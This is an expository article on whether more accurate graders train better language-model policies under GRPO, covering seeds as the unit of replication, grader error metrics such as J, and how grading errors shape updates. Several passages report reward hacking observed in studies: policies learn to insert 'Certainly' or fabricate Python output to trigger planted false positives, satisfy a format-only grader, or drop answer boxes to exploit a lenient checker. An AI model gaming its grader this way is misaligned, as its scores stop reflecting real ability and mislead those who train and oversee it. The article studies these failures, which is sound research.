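# Does a better grader train a better policy? Paired seeds and uncertainty in small reinforcement learning experiments

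## Two claims: the grader is more accurate, and the policy it trains is better

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers improve a language model after its initial training on text. The model answers a set of prompts, a grader gives each answer a numerical score (the reward), and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. The term grader here includes verifiers, judges and reward models.

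*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts graders by what they compare an answer with. An answer checker extracts the final answer and matches it against a reference. An execution-based grader runs the answer, for instance by giving a program test inputs and checking its outputs. A model-based grader is a language model that judges the answer. Every kind makes mistakes. A string-matching checker may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and a program may pass a short test suite but fail on other inputs.

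To show that a new grader is better, researchers usually test it on a fixed set of answers whose correctness they already know and show that it classifies more of them correctly. People who build a grader for training also want it to produce a better policy, and showing that takes a different experiment. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robot policies, notes that researchers report the two results separately and rarely for the same grader.

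### One training step

The experiments mostly use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. For each prompt, sample a group of G answers from the current policy. This is the rollout group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per prompt; small experiments often use 8.
3. Run the grader on each answer. In the simplest case the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one.
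4. Compare each reward with the rest of its group. The result is the answer's advantage.
5. Update the weights so that the tokens of answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less so.

For answer i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / (sd(r₁, …, r_G) + ε)

where sd is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the grader accepts three answers out of eight. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each rejected answer about −0.77. Every token of an answer carries the same advantage, including the sound opening steps of a solution that goes wrong in its last line.

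Because of the subtraction in step 4, if the grader accepts all eight answers or rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no update. A grader therefore influences the policy only through differences in the scores it gives to answers to the same prompt.

### Seeds, runs and held-out problems

A training run repeats this step hundreds of times, and chance affects it at several points. The seed is the number that starts the random choices. *WinDOM* (2026), which trains a small model to click on the right element of a screen, reports in unusual detail what its seed controls: which 8,000 training prompts are drawn from a larger pool, the order in which they arrive, and how answers are sampled. All three of its runs started from byte-identical weights. In *DAGent* (2026), the seed also sets the initial values of the adapter, a small set of trainable weights attached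 to a larger model.

Two runs with the same seed can still differ. *Reproducibility* (2018), a page in the documentation for the machine-learning library PyTorch, warns that identical seeds may give different results on different hardware or software releases. If the runs use different graders, their policies also diverge during training, so the same random numbers soon produce different answers.

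In the held-out evaluation, the trained policy answers problems that were not in its training set, and an evaluation grader scores the answers. The same evaluation grader must score every policy in the comparison. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained code-writing models with two different test suites as graders, then had every policy write eight programs for each of 292 held-out tasks and scored all the programs with one suite.

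### Stating the claims

The grader claim concerns a stated set S of answers, each with a label that says whether it is correct. Write acc(g, S) for the share of S that grader g classifies in agreement with the labels. The claim is that

acc(new, S) − acc(old, S) > 0.

A claim that one grader is more accurate than another is specific to the set of answers on which they were compared. A grader can be more accurate on answers from last year's models but less accurate on answers from the policy someone now wants to train.

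For the outcome claim, let Y(g, s) be the held-out score of the policy that comes out of training with grader g and seed s. The effect of changing the grader is

Δ = average over seeds s of [Y(new, s) − Y(old, s)]

and the outcome claim is that Δ > 0. An experimenter who trains with n seeds observes n of these differences and uses their mean as an estimate of Δ. Other work on noisy training defines its target in the same way: Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, take the difference between two methods' expected scores over seeds, and *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) likewise sets out to estimate expected performance over repeated training runs. Because Δ is an average, it can be positive even though the new grader loses on some seeds.

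Δ has a definite value only for a fixed recipe (starting model, prompts, learning rate and so on), a fixed budget and a fixed evaluation. Changing the budget alone can reverse its sign. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary GRPO with a more elaborate reward that scores intermediate steps by sampling continuations from them. After equal numbers of updates, the elaborate reward led by 1.5 percentage points. After equal numbers of generated tokens, it trailed by 14.3 points, because the continuations used 91% of its tokens.

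### The links between them

Four links connect grader accuracy to the measured score, and a gain in accuracy can be lost at any of them.

1. From accuracy to reward differences within a group. The grader's improvement may lie in answers that the policy never produces, or may leave the comparison between rival answers to one prompt as poor as before.
2. From reward differences to the update. Where the policy's answers to a prompt are all right or all wrong, even a perfect grader yields no update.
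3. From the update to the trained policy. Hundreds of updates compound, and a reward that points the right way at each of them can still do harm if the optimizer follows it too hard.
4. From the trained policy to the measured score. The evaluation uses a limited set of problems and a grader with errors of its own, so a real improvement may not register, or an unreal one may.

None of these worries is purely theoretical. On the first, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) points out that its agreement scores, which count individual verdicts, do not measure whether competing answers receive the right relative advantages. A related problem arises when rewards are graded on a scale. Accuracy then usually means ranking pairs of answers correctly, but a grader can rank every pair correctly while giving all the answers nearly the same score. *What Makes a Reward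 Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a simplified policy, training with such a grader can be arbitrarily slow, and slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. On the third link, Singh and colleagues found that the updates from their elaborate reward aligned closely with an independent estimate of the direction that raises accuracy (a mean cosine of 0.84, where 1 is perfect alignment), but with a high weight on that reward, the policy ended 12.4 points below ordinary GRPO.

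Each update also changes the policy and therefore its answers, and the grader's accuracy on those answers may differ from its accuracy on the labelled set. The answers shift systematically, because training pushes the policy toward whatever the grader rewards, including wrong answers that it accepts.

The evidence is mixed on how often a more accurate grader trains a better policy in practice. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark of graders for mathematics and engineering, reports that accuracy on the benchmark predicted the final performance of the trained policies, with R² (the share of variance that a straight line accounts for) of 0.937 for an 8-billion-parameter policy and 0.920 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Plesner and colleagues, working with medical, legal and financial questions, found that a grader's agreement with reference judges was informative but did not reliably rank graders by the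 policies they trained. On one medical test, GPT oss 20B agreed with the reference judges better than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy it trained scored 0.37, while the policy trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. PRIME deliberately tested a varied set of graders, and over a wide enough range, grader accuracy can correlate strongly with policy quality even when two graders of similar accuracy produce policies that rank in the opposite order. A team that has improved its grader by a few points is comparing two graders of similar accuracy. The reversal in the medical test is also uncertain, because each score comes from a single completed training run and another seed might have given a different gap.

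### What counts as one observation

The two claims draw on very different amounts of data. The grader is already trained, so each labelled answer is a new test of its accuracy. Five thousand labelled answers give close to five thousand observations, or somewhat fewer if many of them respond to the same prompt.

For the claim that the new grader trains a better policy, the sample size is the number of training runs. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest thing to which an experimenter can independently assign a treatment, and the observational unit as the smallest thing from which one takes a measurement. Here the treatment is the grader, and the experimenter assigns it to a whole training run, because nobody can train one policy with the old grader for some test questions and the new grader for others. The run is therefore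 the unit of replication, and the policy's answers are measurements taken on it.

In Zhang's experiment, eight programs for each of 292 tasks make 2,336 scored answers per policy, and ten policies (five seeds, two graders) make 23,360, but these give only five paired differences. The imbalance between graded answers and results is even greater in training. An ordinary run in Singh and colleagues' study graded 64 answers at each of 584 updates, more than 37,000 in all, and produced one policy with one expected score.

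Treating the answers as independent replicates is pseudoreplication, an old error in other sciences. *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) examined published experiments in which researchers treated parent animals and measured the offspring, much as an experimenter here treats a run and measures its answers. Only 22% of the studies replicated the right unit, and 46% committed pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a computing example, in which a network simulation that runs once and transmits a million packets provides "one experimental unit, observed a million times."

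A larger test reduces only some of the uncertainty. Knopov and Shvai split the variance of a run's score into a part that comes from the seed and a part that comes from the choice of test items, and adding items shrinks only the second part. If each part has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the score of a single run has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and even an infinitely long test would only reduce it to 1.0. Only more runs reduce the uncertainty in Δ that comes from the seeds.

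A confidence interval computed over test questions, with one run per grader, can establish that those two particular policies differ, but not whether the graders or the seeds caused the difference. It is therefore not enough to support the outcome claim. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) trained each configuration once and states that its intervals apply to fixed outputs and "do not describe variation across training runs." *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) follows the corresponding rule for studies with several seeds by never counting prompts or sampled answers as independent training runs.

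### Why the training reward cannot settle it

Every run produces a curve of the average reward at each step. Comparing these curves doesn't show which policy is better when the arms use different graders, because each arm's training grader computes its reward. Suppose two identical policies are each right half the time. The average reward would be 50% with a perfect grader and 55% with a lenient one that also accepts a tenth of the wrong answers, a difference due entirely to the graders.

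Zhang's experiment shows the same thing at full scale. One arm trained on the tests that come with a set of Python exercises, about three per task, and the other on roughly a hundred automatically generated tests per task. The three-test arm scored 8.37 points higher on training reward but 0.20 points lower on held-out tasks, with a 90% interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher.

A rising reward curve within one arm is weak evidence too. It shows that the optimizer is increasing whatever the grader rewards. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an extreme case, where the grader for a set of school mathematics problems checked only the format of the answer. The policy reached the right format 97% of the time, so its reward was near its maximum, but its true accuracy had risen only a third as much as that of policies trained with an exact grader.

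Scoring held-out problems with the training grader does not fix this. The problems are new, but the policy has had hundreds of updates to adapt to that grader's errors. Singh and colleagues observed this with a grader that checked the boxed answer or, if there was no box, the last number in the text. Some policies gradually stopped boxing their answers. In as many as 49 of one study's 408 evaluations, accuracy under this lenient grader was more than ten points higher than under a strict one.

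Using one grader to evaluate both arms puts their scores on the same scale, but that grader may still favour an arm whose training grader it resembles. Zhang's experiment scored every policy with generated tests of the same kind that had rewarded one of the two arms. Any bias from this resemblance should have helped that arm, yet it led by only 0.20 points.

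## Measuring how accurately a grader classifies

A grader that only accepts or rejects answers can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Its confusion matrix counts these four outcomes over a set of labelled answers.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Wrong answer | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

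- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all answers.
- True positive rate (TPR, also called recall) = TP / (TP + FN), the share of correct answers that the grader accepts.
- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The true negative rate is 1 − FPR.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of accepted answers that are correct.
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
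- J (Youden's index) = TPR − FPR.

J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, such as a grader that accepts everything. J is negative if the grader accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones. Some papers instead report balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1) / 2 and ranks graders in the same order.

### How the share of correct answers changes the score

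TPR depends only on the correct answers in the set and FPR only on the wrong ones, so neither changes when the set contains more of one kind. Accuracy, precision and F1 usually do. Take an invented grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones:

| Correct answers in the set | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 33% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 85% | 82% | 0.86 | 0.70 |
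| 90% | 89% | 98% | 0.94 | 0.70 |

In the first row, a grader that rejected every answer would have 90% accuracy, nine points higher than this grader's, but its J would be zero.

Another problem with F1 is that it depends on which class counts as positive. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested graders that check an AI agent's work against a rubric, a list of criteria that are each met or unmet. They treated "unmet" as the positive class. A grader that always answered "unmet" would get an F1 of 0.504 on their investment-banking tasks, where 34% of the criteria were unmet, and 0.747 on their personal-assistant tasks, where 60% were. An F1 of 0.75 would therefore show some skill on the banking tasks but none on the personal-assistant tasks.

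*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to prefer J for comparing models. If a policy answers a share x of problems correctly, the grader accepts a share TPR·x + FPR·(1 − x) of its answers. Two policies whose true accuracies differ by Δx therefore appear to differ by J·Δx. If J is 0.70, a true gap of 10 points appears as a gap of 7. This applies to both the training grader and the evaluation grader.

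Which grader ranks higher can depend on the measure. In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable responses, while Judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. B scores higher on accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and F1, but A scores higher on J (0.61 against 0.49). J gives a point of TPR and a point of FPR equal weight, although the two kinds of error can do different amounts of harm in training, so it is safest to report both rates beside J.

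### Agreement with a reference judge

All these formulas treat the labels as correct. If the labels are another judge's verdicts, the results measure agreement with that judge. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), for example, describes choosing a training grader by how well its judgments on 40 answers correlated with reference judgments. The chosen grader's average correlation was 0.71. If a candidate shares a bias with the reference, say toward long answers, the shared errors raise its score.

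Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, show that judges can agree more with one another without agreeing more with experts, so higher agreement alone doesn't show that a rubric is better. They found the rubric clauses on which five judge models disagreed most and had one of the five rewrite them. On a set of news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) rose by 0.069, with a 95% interval from 0.046 to 0.092. Their rank correlation with expert ratings changed by −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021.

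Test suites, like labels, can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that the short suites in Zhang's experiment accepted 15.3% of the untrained model's programs that the longer suites rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong, so the longer suites, used as the reference, had mistakenly rejected the other half.

Human labels are better but not exact. The two physicians who labelled *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese set of medical conversations, agreed with each other at a balanced F1 of 0.756, where both classes count equally. Against the adjudicated labels, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.850 as a grader. When a grader scores that close to the physicians, a further gain of a point or two may only reflect whose opinion prevailed in the adjudication.

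### A worked comparison

In an invented example, a team samples 8 answers to each of 250 prompts, labels all 2,000 answers, and runs the old and new graders on each one. The new grader is right on 200 answers that the old one misjudged, and wrong on 60 that the old one judged correctly. Accuracy therefore rises by (200 − 60) / 2,000, or 7 percentage points.

Because both graders judged the same answers, the analysis can work with differences. Let dᵢ be +1 if only the new grader is right about answer i, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Then

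mean of d = (200 − 60) / 2,000 = 0.07

variance of d = (200 + 60) / 2,000 − 0.07² = 0.125

standard error = √(0.125 / 2,000) = 0.0079

and the 95% interval is 0.07 ± 1.96 × 0.0079, or about 5.5 to 8.5 points. Pairing helps. Suppose the accuracies were 80% and 87%. Had the team tested each grader on its own separate set of 2,000 answers, the interval would have run from 4.7 to 9.3.

This calculation assumes that the 2,000 differences are independent, which they are not. If a checker cannot parse a square root, it will probably misjudge every correct answer to a prompt whose solution contains one. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this clustering on 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics prompts, using the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if errors are unrelated to the prompt, and 1 if the grader misjudges either all eight answers or none.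 Xin estimated ρ at 0.53 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.56). It was near zero for answers with a unit attached and 0.69 for answers with square roots.

With m answers per prompt, clustering multiplies the variance of the mean by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 7 × 0.53 ≈ 4.7

The standard error grows by a factor of about 2.2, the square root of this number, so the interval widens to about 3.6 to 10.4 points. For this purpose, the 2,000 answers carry as much information as about 425 independent ones.

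The value of 0.53 is only a stand-in, because it describes the errors of one checker, while the interval depends on the correlation of the differences between two graders. Xin also computed it from rule-based verdicts against the answer key, without human labels, and notes that some of the correlation may reflect how hard each prompt is. But the new grader is more accurate on answers of this kind whatever the exact value. Even if ρ were 1, the design effect would be 8 and the interval would run from 2.6 to 11.4 points, entirely above zero.

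A team with real data doesn't need to use a correlation from elsewhere. It can average the differences within each prompt and compute the standard error from the 250 averages, or it can bootstrap by resampling whole prompts, keeping both graders' verdicts on all eight answers together. Han and Kim resampled whole articles and conversations this way.

The 7-point gain in accuracy also doesn't show what kind of errors the new grader makes. Suppose half of the answers are correct, all 200 repaired errors were correct answers that the old grader rejected, and all 60 new errors are wrong answers that the new grader accepts. TPR then rises by 20 points and FPR by 6, so the new grader is easier to fool even though it is more accurate.

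### Error rates of real graders

Rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, collected 8,000 answers from language models, and had GPT-4o label whether each matched the answer key. Two people checked 200 of the labels and agreed closely with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.93). Fewer than 1% of the answers that three popular checkers accepted were wrong. But the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder datasets.

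A grader's accuracy can depend heavily on the form of the answer. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,000 answers, half of them correct, each labelled by at least two people. The rule checker math-verify scored 83.6% on numerical answers and 8.6% on answers in words. A checker that rejected every answer would score 50% on a balanced set, so the 8.6% suggests that the benchmark counts any answer the checker cannot parse as an error, whether it was labelled correct or incorrect.

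Model judges handle varied wording much better, and the best of them reached 95.8% on the same set. Yan and colleagues then collected 1,000 harder answers on which five judge models had split three to two. The best score on these was 72.6%, only 1.7 points higher than a grader would get by rejecting every answer, since 70.9% of them are wrong.

Judges also differ in the kinds of errors they make. For *VerifyBench*, a separate benchmark with the same name, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected one model's answers to 3,989 advanced science questions and had experts label them. Judges trained for verification were the most accurate but rejected correct answers in unusual forms. General-purpose models accepted more of those answers but were also more likely to accept wrong ones.

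The danger with a test suite is that it may pass a wrong program. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests, in which an automated attacker found a known-wrong fix that passed on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. The attacker searched for such fixes deliberately, so the rate among ordinary wrong fixes may be much lower.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured ordinary error rates for tests that a coding agent writes itself. The tests were run on a frozen bank of repairs, with the benchmark's own tests as labels. After the agent was trained to write tests that catch wrong repairs, its tests accepted 80% of the correct repairs and 12.6% of the wrong ones. Precision was still only 41.7%, as these rates imply if roughly one repair in ten is correct.

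The table sets these rates beside others that Gupta and Joshi collected. J is calculated here from the two error rates.

| Grader | Answers it judged | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | MATH-500 problems | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Language-model judge | MATH-500 problems | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 | Gupta and Joshi |
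| Reward model (AceMath-7B) | Correct answers and artificially corrupted ones | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Agent-written tests, before training | Bank of software repairs | 32.0% | 30.0% | 0.38 | Mohsin and colleagues |
| Agent-written tests, after training | Same bank | 20.0% | 12.6% | 0.67 | Mohsin and colleagues |

Only rows that share a set of answers can be compared directly. The model-based graders tend to be lenient. The reward model is an exception, but the wrong answers it graded were synthetic and may have been unusually easy to spot.

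Rubric graders fall in a similar range. Dücker and colleagues had two investment bankers label each of 2,464 criteria, and a senior reviewer settled the labels. The bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, and the four graders misjudged between 9.2% and 18.5% of them. Because the criteria come from only 24 tasks, the researchers resampled tasks to compute their intervals.

### From a fixed bank to the policy's own answers

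J depends on which wrong answers are being graded, but not on how many of the answers are wrong. In the study by Mohsin and colleagues, the trained agent's tests rejected 91% of wrong repairs made with familiar kinds of artificial bug, but only 74% of natural wrong repairs from other models. The ranking of graders can also change from one set of tasks to another. On the banking tasks of Dücker and colleagues, a grader that reads text extracted from the agent's files made slightly fewer errors than one that reads a log of the agent's actions (10.3% against 11.1%). On the personal-assistant tasks, where graders often had to determine whether a message had been sent, the error rate was 21.8% for the grader that reads file text and 7.6% for the one that reads the log.

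The policy usually gets stronger during training. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how a stronger answering model affects a grader. They had 15 models answer 2,347 mathematics problems, along with knowledge and reasoning questions, and then judge one another's answers without an answer key. When Qwen2.5-72B judged the mathematics answers, its true negative rate was 0.68 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.17 for the much stronger Qwen3-32B, which means it accepted about five of every six wrong answers from the stronger model. Their explanation is that weak models contradict themselves or make other surface errors, while strong models carry an early mistake through a coherent argument. They checked the answers for surface errors and found fewer in those from stronger models.

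J cannot exceed the true negative rate, so it was at most 0.17 for the stronger model. Accuracy might not reveal the problem. In the following example, all the figures are invented except the two true negative rates. A policy starts with 30% of its answers correct and the grader accepts 90% of those, so accuracy is 75% and J is 0.58. Later, 90% of the policy's answers are correct and the grader accepts 98% of those, so accuracy rises to 90% while J falls to 0.15.

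This evidence is limited because Zhou and colleagues compared different models instead of following one policy through training. Their judges also had no answer key, which protects a grader from a persuasive argument that ends in the wrong number. Gupta and Joshi point out that it is still a hypothesis that graders with a key deteriorate in the same way. Huang and colleagues observed a change in the other error rate for rule checkers, which rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solved problems whose answers are complicated to write down.

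Comparisons between ready-made models also don't capture how training shifts a policy toward wrong answers that the grader accepts. This shift can raise the grader's FPR even if its verdict on any given answer never changes.

### Auditing a grader during training

The remedy is to measure the grader on answers the policy produces. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training. An audit for comparing two graders could run as follows.

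1. Save a random sample of answers at fixed steps from runs in both arms. Each policy adapts to its own grader, so the old-grader runs may never produce the errors that the new grader rewards.
2. Run both graders on every saved answer. If a grader is a language model, run it several times. The makers of *JHealthBench-L* excluded any grader that gave unreadable output on more than 1% of items or agreed with itself on fewer than 90% across three gradings.
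3. Sort the answers into those that both graders accept, those that both reject and those on which they disagree. Label a random sample from each group, with a larger share of the disagreements.
4. Have two people label each answer without knowing the verdicts or the arm, and a third settle their differences.
5. Weight each group by its true size, then compute TPR, FPR and J for each grader at each step, with intervals from resampling prompts.

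Step 3 saves much of the labelling. When two graders give opposite verdicts, exactly one is right, and answers on which they agree don't affect the difference in their accuracy. In the worked example, labels for the 260 disputed answers would have been enough to establish the 7-point gain. Estimating J still requires labels from the other groups, because the disagreements never include wrong answers that both graders accept. Xin's human-labelled sample of 5,556 answers deliberately covered cases where checkers agreed and cases where they disagreed, so without weights like those in step 5, its accuracy figures would not describe ordinary output.

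Published audits tend to be small. For *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), a medical model, one doctor labelled 200 judgments on the policy's own outputs. In this check, the training grader had an F1 of 0.81 and the evaluation grader 0.85. For scale, an accuracy of 80% measured on 200 independent answers has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way.

FPR is even harder to estimate late in training, when wrong answers are scarce. If 90% of the policy's answers are correct, 200 labeled answers include only about 20 wrong ones. If the grader accepts 3 of them, the estimated FPR is 15%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 36%. To get a usable estimate, a team has to label more answers at the end of training than at the start, or sample more heavily from prompts the policy still often fails and use weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

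## How grading errors reach the policy's updates

GRPO's comparison of rewards within a rollout group cancels some grading errors and magnifies others.

### The signal that survives random errors

Let r* be the true reward of an answer (1 if it is correct, 0 if it is wrong) and r the reward that the grader gives it. Assume for now that errors are random, so that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. A correct answer then receives a 1 with probability TPR, and a wrong answer with probability FPR. Since J = TPR − FPR, both cases fit in one line:

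E[r | r*] = FPR + J × r*

The invented grader from the last section accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so correct answers get an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones get 0.2.

GRPO next subtracts the group's mean reward. The constant FPR appears in every answer's expected reward and therefore also in the mean, so it cancels:

E[rᵢ − mean(r)] = J × (r*ᵢ − mean(r*))

If three of eight answers are correct, a perfect grader scores the correct ones 0.625 above the mean and the wrong ones 0.375 below it. With J = 0.7, these distances shrink to 0.44 and 0.26 on average, but the update still favors correct answers. At J = 0 it favors neither, and when J is negative it favors wrong answers. These are averages over many groups, and in any single group a grading error can reward a wrong answer at the expense of a correct one.

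Dividing by the group's standard deviation adds a second effect. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in large groups the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong answers by J/σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q is the share of answers that the grader accepts. For a policy that is right 37.5% of the time, this gap is 2.07 with a perfect grader and 1.40 with the invented one, which is 68% as large and close to the ratio J. For a policy that is right 95% of the time, the gap falls from 4.59 to 2.05, or to 45% of its value. A perfect grader's rewards barely vary when the policy is this strong, so GRPO divides by a small number and amplifies the few differences in reward. Grading errors make the rewards vary more, which removes much of that amplification.

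A team that knows both error rates can use the formula to correct the reward, because (r − FPR) / J equals the true reward on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a correction of this kind and another that needs only the false negative rate (FNR, equal to 1 − TPR). Gupta and Joshi point out that such corrections must be applied after group normalization, which would otherwise cancel them. When a checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, training with the FNR-only correction scored 31.2, against 20.4 without correction. With real graders, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

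### Groups in which every answer gets the same verdict

Because a group with identical rewards produces no update, a new grader can correct many verdicts without changing training. In the last section's comparison, the new grader corrected the verdicts on 200 answers and misjudged 60 that the old one had judged correctly. Suppose the 200 answers were 25 complete groups of eight correct answers that the old grader could not parse. The old grader rejected every answer in these groups and the new one accepts every answer, so neither produces an update from them. Grading accuracy would rise by 7 points, but any change in training would come from the 60 new errors. This example is extreme, but Xin's intraclass correlation of 0.53 shows that real checker errors cluster by prompt.

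The opposite can also happen. If a group contains one correct answer and the old grader rejects it, the group contributes nothing to the update. A new grader that accepts it gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38, so correcting one verdict creates a strong update. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked such false rejections while training Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based checker, by comparing the checker's verdicts with a language model's labels at each step. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected answers audited in the study were correct.

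Researchers can compare two graders before any training by running both on the same groups of sampled answers and counting the groups in which the advantages differ. If the advantages differ in only a few groups, the trained policies will probably differ little too, however much the graders differ in accuracy.

### Random, persistent and learnable errors

The J formula covers only random errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these with systematic errors, which depend on the question or on what the answer contains. Random errors have the same FPR and FNR throughout training, but the rates of systematic errors can change because the policy may learn to trigger or avoid them.

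Some systematic errors affect only particular prompts. If the answer key for a prompt is wrong, the grader rejects every correct answer to that prompt and accepts one wrong answer. TPR on the prompt is zero, so J there is negative if the policy sometimes gives that wrong answer, even if J over the whole training set is high. The error recurs each time the prompt comes up, so it never averages out.

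Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on incorrect answer keys. Its accuracy ended 8.5 to 10.0% lower than with clean keys, and no higher than when the grader only checked that the answer was in a box. Gupta and Joshi add that the wrong keys were the model's own wrong answers, and that the drop in accuracy grew with their share, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, averaged over five mathematics tests. The correction that uses the FNR failed here even with the true error rates. Persistent errors may not always do this much harm. The short test suites in Zhang's experiment accepted many wrong programs without a detectable loss on held-out tasks.

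The most damaging errors are false positives that the policy can learn to trigger. Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in an otherwise exact grader for long decimal sums and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. When the grader accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the policy began mostly sound solutions with the word and stopped improving at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under the exact grader. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the policy learned to write Python-like code and then make up its output.

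In another run, the grader accepted wrong answers that were close to the right number. By about step 50, its false positive rate had risen to nearly 1. It then gave every answer within almost every group the same reward, so learning stalled.

Planted false negatives did less harm. When the grader rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark, the policy stopped using the mark and eventually did about as well as a policy trained with the exact grader.

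Error rates measured before training did not predict these outcomes. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right number caused a collapse, while accepting them on both sides caused only a plateau, even though the error rate was strictly higher. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, a better predictor was how often the starting model produced the trigger, multiplied by how much the trigger raised an answer's advantage. Chance also plays a part. They report that training with a language-model judge led to collapse in 5 of 10 seeds.

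### Experiments that inject noise

To isolate the effect of grading errors, researchers train with an exact grader and flip a chosen share of its verdicts. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest grid of such experiments, combining six false positive rates, six false negative rates and three group sizes for each of two small models. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) flipped the verdicts of whole rollout groups (this study is separate from the medical, legal and financial one described earlier). Gupta and Joshi summarize two more experiments, one in which Lv and colleagues flipped all the verdicts on randomly chosen questions and one in which El Mansouri and colleagues flipped each verdict independently.

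| Experiment | Policy and task | Verdicts flipped | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python problems | None | 20.8% solved (12.8% before training) |
| Rad and colleagues | Same | 20% of wrong answers, 10% of correct ones (J = 0.7) | 18.6% |
| Rad and colleagues | Same | 50% of both (J = 0) | 13.4% |
| Rad and colleagues | Same | 60% of wrong answers, 50% of correct ones (J = −0.1) | 0.2% |
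| Egashira and colleagues | OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, decimal sums | 20% or 50% of one kind | Slower learning, mostly with a similar endpoint |
| Mitsuhashi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B, school mathematics | 0 to 50% of each kind | Lowest accuracy when both rates were high |
| Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye | Qwen3 8B, short Python exercises | All verdicts in 20% of groups | Less than 1 point below clean training (95% interval from 2.9 below to 1.8 above) |
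| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | All verdicts on 40% of questions | 72.0%, against 75.9% without noise |
| Lv and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | All verdicts on 30% of questions | Collapse |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Several models | Independent flips | 0.2 to 30.7 points below clean training |

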